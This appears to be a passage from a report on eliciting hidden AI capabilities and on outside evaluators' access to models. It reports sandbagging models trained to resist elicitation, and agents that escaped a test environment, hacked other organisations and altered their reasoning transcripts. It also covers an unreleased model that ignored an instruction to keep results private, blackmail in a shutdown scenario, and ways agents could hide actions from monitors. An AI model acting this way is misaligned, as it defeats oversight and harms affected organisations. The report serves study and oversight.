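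Later researchers built models whose abilities were harder to elicit. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained models to resist reward-based elicitation of the kind OpenAI had used, although fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the models' abilities. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a model to report easy security flaws in code but not hard ones. They then measured how many of the hard flaws different models reported before and after two kinds of short retraining.

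| | Before retraining | After training on unrelated chats | After training on a weaker model's answers about flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2% | 32.0% | 23.5% |
| Password-locked model | 0.7% | 31.4% | 61.4% |
| Finke and colleagues' model | 0% | 3.3% | 7.8% |

In its private reasoning, the new model still identified the hard flaws about as often as the original did, so it had kept the ability. After eight times as much training on unrelated chats, it reported 40% of the hard flaws, and with more training than that its output became incoherent. The test used only 51 examples of hard flaws, and the researchers had trained the model specifically to resist such methods, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models would behave this way.

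Retraining can also lower a model's score. In the top row, the same retraining cut the original model's score by more than half, even though that model had no hidden abilities. A tester who saw the password-locked model rise to 31.4% after the unrelated chats might take that as its full ability, when its actual ability was probably about twice as high.

Fine-tuning on correct examples is still the most widely adopted method for recovering hidden performance, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Other methods now change a model's internal activity instead. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models. But the internal pattern they had to change depended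 on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reward-based training had caused the underperformance. An evaluator facing an unfamiliar model may not know the cause, or whether the model is underperforming at all.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test might behave differently than in ordinary use, for example by deliberately doing worse on the test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of such recognition in 41.1% of samples when GPT-6 Astra reasoned at length. This figure doesn't show that Astra underperformed, since a model can recognise a test and still do its best.

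*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test for that tendency. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on invented documents that made it plausible that high scores on a certain test would lead to the removal of abilities. They then told the model that it had answered ten questions correctly and that one more correct answer would trigger the removal. Deliberately getting the next question wrong shows that the model might sandbag when it has a reason to. It doesn't establish that the model's score on any real test is too low, because that would require knowing its true ability.

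In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests have a basic limit, because a model that hides a property during testing can produce the same results as one that never had it. They want evaluators to examine models' internal activity as well, though they acknowledge that current methods aren't mature enough to settle whether a property is hidden or absent.

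Bowen and colleagues recommend treating every pre-mitigation score as a minimum and leaving a margin for what the test may have missed. This is sensible, but nobody knows how large the margin should be. A score of 20% from thorough testing needs a smaller margin than the same score from a few simple prompts, so developers should report how thoroughly they tested the model.

### When fine-tuning teaches the ability

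Fine-tuning can also make a model look more capable than it was, because the training may teach the skill it is supposed to uncover. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that an improvement after training doesn't by itself show which happened. Wallace and colleagues attribute their gains in biology partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater skill. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to distinguish teaching a skill from eliciting it, but evaluators still need practical ways to do this.

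As in a relearning test, the amount of training is a clue to whether the model already had the ability, because one worked example cannot teach a model to program but several thousand might. Evaluators can also test the model on facts left out of the retraining, as Deeb and Roger did, or give the same training to a model that never learned the subject.

Suppose training raises the first model's score from 10% to 70% and the untaught model's from 10% to 30%. If both models learn equally fast, about 20 points of the first model's 60-point gain come from what the training taught it, and the other 40 from knowledge it already had. But a suitable untaught model is rarely available.

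If a model's weights will be public, anyone can train it further, so an estimate of the danger should include whatever someone could cheaply teach it. OpenAI therefore tried both to remove gpt-oss's refusals and to improve its skills. Using the same procedure on a closed model that customers can't fine-tune would overstate what they could get from it.

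## The arguments for and against giving researchers access to raw behaviour

The developer of a closed model decides who may test it without its safeguards. Many researchers want outsiders to be allowed to do this, while opponents worry about theft, misuse and dangerous publications. The version a researcher needs depends on the question. Studying how tuning alters stereotypes requires the base model, assessing biological risk requires a helpful-only version, and testing an output filter only requires a way to switch the filter off.

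Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, a tester can send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each token. White-box access lets the tester examine the model's weights and internal activity, and fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access gives the tester information about how the developer made and uses the model, including its training data, documentation and internal test results.

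### Checking a company's safety claims

The best-known argument for access is about evidence:

1. A claim that a model is safe covers everything it might do, including things it has not yet done.
2. Answers that have passed through refusals and filters are a small and selective sample of what it might do.
3. So a tester who sees only those answers cannot confirm the claim.

A test that finds no harmful answers proves little about how a model will behave in wide use. If a model gave harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 requests, a tester who sent 3,000 randomly chosen requests would still see none about 5% of the time, because 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a product that handles ten million requests a day would give 10,000 harmful answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, and a model that misbehaves only after a rare phrase could pass millions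 of ordinary tests.

Casper and colleagues add that a black-box tester cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. Their example is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only look for pandering in conversations, but white-box access also lets them check whether the model's internal activity differs between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. If classifiers can't tell the two groups apart from this activity, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat them differently, though a better classifier might still find a difference.

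In 2026, Seth and Sankarapu applied a similar argument to regulation. They accept that tests of behaviour can show that a model has an ability, or measure its bias, but object to using such tests to show that it has no hidden objective. They examined 21 laws, recommendations and voluntary frameworks, and compared the access that each one's evidence seems to require with the access that independent testers routinely get. In each of the seven they studied most closely, the available access was insufficient for at least one claim. Their ratings involve judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts.

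They also cite experiments in which probes of a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Suppose that one model in ten is hiding something and that all ten pass every behavioural test. Passing leaves the probability that a given model is hiding something at 10%. If a probe with a 95% detection rate then raises no alarm, the probability falls to

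(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.6%

This is optimistic, because the published rates come from scenarios researchers constructed and apply to single responses rather than whole models. But it shows why internal evidence could be valuable even when a model's answers look perfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reasonably argues that black-box testing should be the minimum requirement for an audit, partly because it reflects how a system behaves in practice. If the public can reach a model only through a filtered product, an auditor should test that product first. Casper and colleagues don't dispute that black-box tests are useful.

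The defence is weaker when a model can recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with that ability could appear harmless during evaluation and behave differently afterwards. Tests of a product also do not predict what happens if someone steals the weights. The argument for deeper access is therefore strong for claims about what a model cannot do or would never do, though black-box access may be enough for claims about how often a chatbot gives its users bad medical advice.

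### The untreated model as a comparison

Researchers also need access to base models to measure the effects of tuning. They do this by comparing the tuned model with the base model, which serves as the untreated control. Hardly anyone outside the largest companies can afford to train a comparable base model, so researchers can make this comparison for a leading model only if its developer lets them study the earlier version.

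Sun and colleagues could trace a bias to tuning only because they had both the base and tuned versions of Llama 3. Seth and Sankarapu want a similar comparison in safety audits, to show that the internal pattern behind a refusal appeared during safety training and not before. They concede that companies have commercial reasons to protect their base models, and that secure hardware cannot yet run this comparison on the largest ones.

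Open models give researchers some of the access they need. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists several whose developers have published the weights, most or all of the training data and the training software, including Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Swiss model Apertus. It also notes that much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of closed models came from work on open ones. Researchers studying tuning in general may therefore not need access to Claude or GPT-6 Astra. However, findings from small models don't always carry over to larger ones, so researchers studying a particular commercial model need access to that model.

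The base model is especially interesting for studying what a model says about itself. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and state that the document plays a crucial part in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. When Claude describes its values, it may therefore be repeating what it learned from the document. If a company trained a model to deny having feelings, or to express uncertainty about them, the model's answers would be similarly poor evidence of whether it has them.

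Researchers could ask the same questions of the base model and of versions from each stage of tuning. If an answer appears only after a stage that trained the model to give it, it probably reflects that training. But an answer that was there from the start isn't necessarily more sincere, because a base model continues text, and its training documents contain many descriptions of feelings by people and by fictional robots. The comparison can show where a statement came from, and so how much weight to give it, but not whether it is true.

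### Reasoning that users see only in summary

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some companies show users only a summary of it. The argument for giving researchers the full text, or raw chain of thought, is that the reasoning sometimes contains evidence that the answer lacks, and a summary can omit it. A researcher who sees only the summary may therefore miss a sign that the model was withholding something or planning to cheat.

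The first premise has good support. DeepSeek's reasoning showed censorship that was not visible in its answers, and Finke and colleagues' model still identified security flaws that it no longer reported. An incomplete record can also mislead investigators. Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank, said that the agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had tried to cover their tracks and alter their reasoning transcripts (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

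A model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of how it reached its answer, though. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions often misrepresent how they made them. Seth and Sankarapu describe a study of reasoning models in which an internal signal associated with refusing dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, but the output showed no trace of the drop. Raw reasoning therefore supplements access to internal activity but cannot replace it.

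Companies also have reasons to keep a model's unedited reasoning private. A rival could train its own model on the transcripts, and the reasoning may contain dangerous details that the final answer omits. Publishing the reasoning would also tempt companies to train the model to make it look better. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for visibly planning to misbehave can teach it to hide the plan and still misbehave. Companies could avoid most of these problems by showing the unedited reasoning only to a limited group of researchers and not training the model to make it presentable.

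### "I won't" and "I don't know"

The argument from honesty holds that companies shouldn't design products to mislead users about what the products can do, so a model that withholds an answer should do so openly. Suppose the developer who wants to hide the WHO's founding year trains its assistant to reply, "I don't know when the WHO was founded." That reply is false and misleads users, because the fact is still in the weights. "I won't tell you" would conceal the year just as well and would be true.

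Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* illustrates the difference between refusing and claiming to be unable with a parent who has decided that her small daughter has eaten enough raisins. The parent says that there are none left instead of saying that she won't give her any more. The post counts such a denial as a form of sandbagging.

Claude's constitution addresses the same choice by saying that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes the passage and says that being open about holding back is a good rule for people too.

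The general principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) cover openness at the product level. OpenAI aims to give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible, and promises that they can always get a "transparent experience" through its own consumer products. It encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles on customisation, but doesn't require them to. Someone using another company's chatbot may therefore have less assurance of openness than someone using ChatGPT, even if both run on the same model. Anthropic's rule is more specific, because it covers what Claude should do in a single reply.

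Unlearning makes honesty harder to judge. When a model treated with Peleg and colleagues' method outputs a statement that it cannot verify a fact, the statement is true only if the method removed the fact rather than suppressing it. A developer could describe such a model sincerely and still be wrong.

Open refusal can also reveal the answer it is meant to withhold. Suppose the assistant says "no" when asked whether the WHO began in 1947, and "no" again for 1949, but declines to answer for 1948. The user can then infer that the year is 1948. To refuse honestly without revealing the year, the assistant would have to decline every question about founding years, including those whose answer is a harmless "no".

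A company could adopt a rule that its models must be honest about what they know, and follow it, without giving outsiders access. But only someone with deeper access could check that it did, because a model can output "I don't know" whether it lacks the knowledge or is concealing it.

### Who decides what the public learns

If a company alone can observe a model without its safeguards, it can choose which findings to publish, and it has a financial interest in favourable ones. Legislators and customers then judge the company by information it has selected. Giving independent researchers access would weaken the company's control over that information.

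Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, uses the incidents of 2026 to make this argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports another case, in which an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI appears to have disclosed this at least ten weeks later, after publicly celebrating the model's achievements in mathematics.

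The law does little to change this. In California, the largest developers must file regular reports on the risks of using their models internally. Transformer found that the state sets no minimum standard for these reports and assigns a single adviser to review them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but companies opposed it and legislators dropped the requirement.

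The companies can point to their own conduct in reply. They disclosed embarrassing incidents that no law clearly required them to report, and OpenAI withdrew the GitHub model until it had improved the safeguards. This is evidence of some good faith, but only the companies could say how many incidents went unreported.

Companies can also restrict research through their ordinary products. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* claims that many companies block requests and limit functions to stop researchers from finding problems. These restrictions hinder research whatever their motive, which is hard to prove because they also prevent misuse.

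Access that a company grants as a favour may do little to reduce the company's power. The company can choose sympathetic evaluators and decline to renew the arrangement with others. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) therefore says that evaluators should control what they publish, and that companies should not own them or make any payment depend on their findings. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that evaluators need privacy too. If the company can watch every test, it is difficult to trust the evaluators' independence or results.

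### Misuse, theft and trade secrets

The main argument against access is that a capable helpful-only model gives dangerous help to whoever controls it. Every additional person with access and every additional copy of the weights creates another opportunity for a leak. A leak of the weights is irreversible, so the developer should keep access as narrow as possible.

Insiders also pose a risk. Transformer describes the worry that a malicious employee with access to an unrestricted model could use it for a cyberattack or pass the weights to a foreign government. Suppose 200 employees have access and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a leak. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Adding 20 equally trustworthy outside evaluators would raise it to nearly 20%, while adding 2,000 would raise it to 89%. These figures are invented and treat the risks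 as independent, but they show that a small group of outsiders may add little to a risk the company already accepts.

Casper and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the additional risk. Evaluators could run chosen experiments on the weights through a programming interface without being able to copy them. They could also develop their tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. For deeper work, they could visit a secure room at the company. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, as the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit facilities. Anyone who leaked information could face penalties under contracts and professional rules, like those for financial auditors.

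A programming interface protects the weights only if it doesn't reveal enough to reconstruct them. For example, if the model multiplies a unit's activity by a weight, and the interface reports an activity of 2 and a product of 0.6, the weight must be 0.3. Someone could rebuild the model without downloading it by repeating this calculation across the network. Casper and colleagues conclude that companies need a way to object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate. They also admit that it is unclear whether companies could get visitors to follow security rules as reliably as employees do unless the law backed those rules.

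Security measures don't protect trade secrets as well, because an evaluator who learns a training method will remember it after leaving. This is a legitimate worry for companies, but it is a commercial objection rather than a safety one. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, also lists risks to the privacy of people whose data an evaluation might expose, and legal risks to researchers who break a product's terms of use. Some of the people NTIA consulted proposed protecting such researchers from liability.

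Publishing training data also carries legal risk. Zingg and colleagues explain that developers often train on web material that includes copyrighted work and personal information. Publishing this data gives potential claimants proof that the developer used their material. They say this risk has already reduced the amount of training data that developers publish. A company may therefore keep its data secret for reasons unrelated to dangerous knowledge.

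### When the finding itself is dangerous

Even with secure access, someone must decide what researchers may publish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguishes a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from an idea hazard, in which a general idea is dangerous even without the details. He also describes an attention hazard, which arises when someone draws attention to especially useful information that is already known.

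A report on a helpful-only model could create any of these. A transcript in which the model corrects someone's laboratory procedure may be a data hazard. An attacker could learn which step to ask about from a statement that the model is unusually good at one step towards a weapon, even if the statement contains no instructions. An overall score on a broad test reveals much less. Publishing a model's score of 60% on a set of biology questions is safer than publishing the questions it got right, but gives other scientists less to check.

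Software researchers face a similar problem when they find a security flaw, and they often give the developer time to repair it before publishing. Zingg and colleagues argue that this delay works less well for language models. Nobody has a quick and reliable way to repair a flaw in the weights, and a person who has downloaded a model can keep using the old version. While software customers have good reason to install repairs that protect their own computers, someone using a model to plan an attack gains nothing from a repair that protects the victim. Publication can also endanger models that the researchers never tested, because different models sometimes share weaknesses.

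However, secrecy keeps defenders as well as attackers from learning. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge how much safety research has depended on published work about open models, though they judge that openness about flaws currently favours attackers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the overall result and a general description of the method, and to let a second vetted team check the details. This protects against careless publication, but the public has to trust both teams.

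### The danger of running an unguarded model

No malicious person was behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, although most objections to access assume that the danger comes from one. OpenAI was testing versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with safeguards "intentionally not enabled", when agents running on them escaped from the isolated environment. Gioino reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag the agents' actions. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests run without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions.

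These incidents suggest that a raw model that can act on computer systems may cause harm while researchers are testing it. If OpenAI couldn't contain its own agents, a university laboratory with less money and fewer security staff might do worse, and every extra test site would add to the risk of a mistake.

That is a good argument against letting outsiders run powerful agents on their own computers, but a weaker one against letting them supervise tests the company already runs or see the results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the Hugging Face incident and argues that evaluators should work inside the companies during development. The problem arose well before the release of a finished model, so outsiders who tested only the finished version couldn't have caught it. Apollo Research has an interest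 in this conclusion because it hopes to become such an evaluator, but its point about timing is correct.

The objection also applies more to some kinds of raw model than to others. A base model that only continues text, with no tools and on an isolated computer, can't break into another company's database. Testers can also remove a model's refusals without connecting it to the internet or turning off the monitoring of its actions, so in principle they can study its raw answers while keeping every safeguard on what it does.

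### Access is not yet evidence

Full access doesn't guarantee a useful result, because an evaluator with the weights, the base model and every reasoning transcript could still run a badly designed test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, published in September 2026 after several companies had promised outsiders more access, discusses how to make evaluators' findings useful.

Specialists share this concern. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, said that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Testing groups of agents instead of single models adds more sources of variation to the results.

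A real finding can lead to an exaggerated conclusion, as happened with a well-known 2025 experiment. Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him, and headlines announced that AI would resort to blackmail if threatened with removal. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had repeatedly changed the scenario to close off other options.

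Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The researchers had shown that a model could choose blackmail in a scenario designed to produce it. The headlines were about how models ordinarily behave, which the researchers had not tested. An experiment with a less contrived scenario might have provided evidence about ordinary behaviour, but more access to the raw model would not have.

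According to Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute criticised many studies of scheming in July 2025 for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. White-box methods can have the same faults. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the strongest objection to their own proposal, because a probe can give repeatable results while detecting the wrong thing. They suggest combining a probe with evidence from intervening in the model's internal activity and from comparing it before and after training. If these three kinds of evidence can't produce repeatable results, they think regulators should ask developers to make narrower claims.

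Evaluators must also be able to affect decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if companies ignore their findings.

Researchers may miss harmful knowledge even with access to a model's raw behaviour. That isn't a reason to deny them access, but it does mean that a company shouldn't cite the presence of outside evaluators as proof of safety.

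### Three ways to share what a raw model does

The practical choice is usually between releasing the weights to everyone, giving vetted researchers limited access, and publishing the company's own results.

| | What outsiders can see | Main risk | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Everything in the released version, for as long as anyone keeps a copy | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights | How the developer really trained the model, and what any unreleased version does |
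| Tiered access for vetted researchers | As much as each researcher's tier permits, possibly including base and helpful-only models | A leak, an accident during testing, or a company that selects friendly researchers | Whether the public can trust findings that few people can check |
| Results without access | Whatever the company reports | Little risk of theft, but some reports may be information hazards | Whether the results are accurate, complete and representative |

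Open release is the most useful option for some purposes. It lets anyone repeat an experiment, prevents the company from withdrawing access, and spreads influence beyond a few companies, although training a rival model remains very expensive. But a released model has usually been through tuning, so researchers don't get the base model unless the developer releases that too.

Outsiders can't confirm how a model was made even if its developer publishes the weights, data and training software. Zingg and colleagues contrast this with open-source software, where users can rebuild a program from the published code and check that it matches the original. Training a large language model twice on the same data normally gives different weights, and few organisations could afford to repeat the training anyway. A handful of harmful documents can also plant a hidden behaviour, and those documents are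 very hard to find among trillions of words. Even users of a fully transparent model therefore have to trust its developer to a large degree. Zingg and colleagues conclude that no one level of transparency is best for every purpose.

Tiered access can limit the risk to what each research question requires. A linguist studying bias may need a base model but not its knowledge of dangerous biology, while a biosecurity specialist may need a helpful-only model in a secure room for a few days. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving evaluators access similar to an employee's under stronger security controls, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Tiered access is the best option for models with dangerous abilities, provided that someone outside the company has a say in who qualifies. If the company alone decides, tiered access could satisfy the scientific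 arguments for access but leave the company with most of its control over information.

A company can publish its test results without giving researchers access to the model's raw behaviour. This is safe, takes few resources and is better than publishing nothing. But if the company reports that its model failed to help with a biological weapon, readers have to trust both the company's honesty and the quality of its testing. This approach works better if a few outsiders can repeat a sample of the tests.

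### If removal worked

Suppose that developers found a method that reliably removed chosen knowledge from a model's weights. Some of these arguments would lose their force.

The argument from honesty would change most. A model that had truly lost the WHO's founding year could answer "I don't know" without deceiving anyone, though the company should still disclose that it had removed the fact, so that users wouldn't assume no answer exists. Stolen weights would also be less dangerous, since a thief couldn't recover the removed knowledge. That would make open release safer and weaken the case for secrecy. But someone could still add the knowledge back with suitable documents, and the model's general skills would remain.

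The argument about checking safety claims would still partly apply. If removal were known to have worked on a particular model, the model's poor answers on the removed subject would fairly reflect its ability. But confirming that removal had worked would require looking inside the model or retraining it, since Lee and colleagues showed with their two student models that matching answers are not enough. A company's claim to have removed a subject would therefore need independent testing just as much as a claim that its model refuses to answer questions about it.

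Several arguments would hold even if no harmful knowledge stayed hidden in the model. Researchers would still need an untreated model to measure the effects of removal, including damage to harmless knowledge. Raw reasoning would still contain evidence about how a model reached its decisions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used general hacking skill, which companies want to keep because it also helps defenders, so removing selected facts would not have made that test safe. Companies would also have as much reason as before to protect their trade secrets.

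If removal worked, the argument about power would become stronger. Today, someone with the weights can often recover a fact that a developer has suppressed, including one that a government wanted to censor. With removal, they could no longer do so, and the only remaining evidence might be an earlier copy of the model, which the company would have no obligation to keep or show to anyone.

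## What access outside researchers have now

By late 2026, a few government institutes and private organisations could test leading closed models in ways the public couldn't. They usually did so under agreements with the developers, who decided which versions to share, for how long, and often what the testers could publish. Two papers from January 2026 make these arrangements easier to compare.

### What each kind of access can settle

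*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access, as Casper and colleagues did. It also covers how much an evaluator knows about the model and how long testing can last. The first of its three levels, AL1, is black-box access with minimal information, which may be enough for a minor update to an existing model. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model significantly more capable than earlier ones. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in ability or a release that depends on the evaluators' results.

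The term "black-box" doesn't specify which version of a model an evaluator is testing. An evaluator who can only exchange text with a helpful-only model has black-box access, but might learn more about the model's knowledge of viruses than one who sees token probabilities but has only the version that refuses.

The table sets out what each kind of access can reveal about concealed knowledge.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
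|---|---|---|
| Answers from the released product | How readily a user can get the information by asking | Whether the model lacks the information it doesn't give |
| Answers from a helpful-only version with filters off | Whether refusals or filters were holding back an answer | Whether unlearning hid the knowledge, or the model is underperforming |
| Token probabilities | Whether the model favours a correct answer that it rarely gives | Whether the weights hold facts that don't affect these probabilities |
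| Permission to fine-tune | Whether training on related facts brings the knowledge back | Whether knowledge that doesn't come back has gone |
| Internal activity and weights | Whether the model represents something that its answers omit | Whether it could put that information to use |
| Training records | Whether the developer left documents out, or trained the model to withhold what they contain | Whether the model worked out the missing facts from other documents |

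Token probabilities also greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a model gives "1948", as a single token, in 1% of its replies about the WHO. An evaluator who sees only the replies needs about 9,500 of them to establish that the rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%, while one who sees the probabilities can read the rate from a single request. Charnock and colleagues point out that request limits can prevent people who test only the public product from getting statistically significant results.

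Evaluators also need time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while some other evaluations have lasted more than 20 working days. A week may be enough to run a prepared set of questions, but it is hardly enough to fine-tune a model, notice that its score has fallen and find out why.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) focus more on how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the lower of their four levels of assurance, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they could rule out any serious deception by it. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The second level involves more confidential information and a broader look at the company.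 The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

A developer could, deliberately or by accident, supply a badly made helpful-only model, and the evaluator would then underestimate what the released model knows. Training records and interviews with the people who built the helpful-only model would make this easier to detect. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have both, with more access when they are supposed to provide more assurance.

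### Government institutes and tests before release

OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the UK institute and with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had by then spent more than a year evaluating the abilities of OpenAI's models in areas such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. OpenAI also worked with the institutes to test its safeguards against biological misuse.

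Some of this work tested the security of finished products. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. Such tests can lead to valuable fixes, but they reveal little about what the underlying model knows.

Tests with reduced safeguards come closer to answering that question. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off, and the US government was due to be among the few with full access to the model's cybersecurity abilities at launch. Even a government tester may not see everything a helpful-only version would reveal, because the model has still been trained to refuse some requests.

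Private evaluators have had similar access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and METR as outside testers, alongside the two governments' institutes. METR is a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and the model's raw chain of thought.

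METR used all of these through a programming interface, so it had what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access to raw behaviour. It could see a good deal that the public couldn't, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account.

Most of these tests take place shortly before release. The British institute, UK AISI, has described a more thorough approach, with tests at several points in a model's development and use. Evaluators might test a model when it outperforms the best earlier models during training, when it gains a tool such as web search, or when its developer begins to let customers fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is especially relevant to suppressed knowledge because customers may be able to train the model to reveal it again.

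### The promise of employee-like access

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two people from METR and one from another non-profit work inside the company to investigate the incident. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually had six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

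METR and Redwood Research also each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August, and the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

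METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators weren't free to disclose what it had removed.

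On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. He promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Evaluators then set out what they thought this should involve. Apollo Research asked for access equivalent to an employee's. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it listed four claims that a developer should be able to make and an evaluator should be able to check:

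1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls.
2. Demanding tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. Someone would notice if the model's reasoning turned to subversion.

A tester who receives only the finished model could investigate the second claim but would find the first and third very difficult to investigate, because they concern events inside the company. METR published a similarly ambitious proposal in October. Ideally, METR's researchers would have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions, including the software for training models and simulating tasks.

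In October, Anthropic announced that METR staff would have employee-like access to its hardware, offices, internal tools and systems. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic told employees to share information with METR, except in categories it considered likely to leak, such as "model architectures" (the designs of its models).

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

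On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in examining models' internal activity.

| Organisation | What it examines | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Relevant code and data, records of reward-based training, answers from intermediate versions | Six people for four months, on agreed claims, models and periods |
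| Goodfire | Training runs and unwanted behaviour that emerges in them | Models' internal activity | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reward-based training run, and probably its monitoring systems | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | A single run, in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | A few models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves |

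This is much more than a public interface offers. Apollo Research can search the training records for the origin of a behaviour, and METR can decide what to look for within the chosen run. Goodfire's work with the model's internal activity could reveal patterns that would not appear in any of its answers. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI, although it plans to publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

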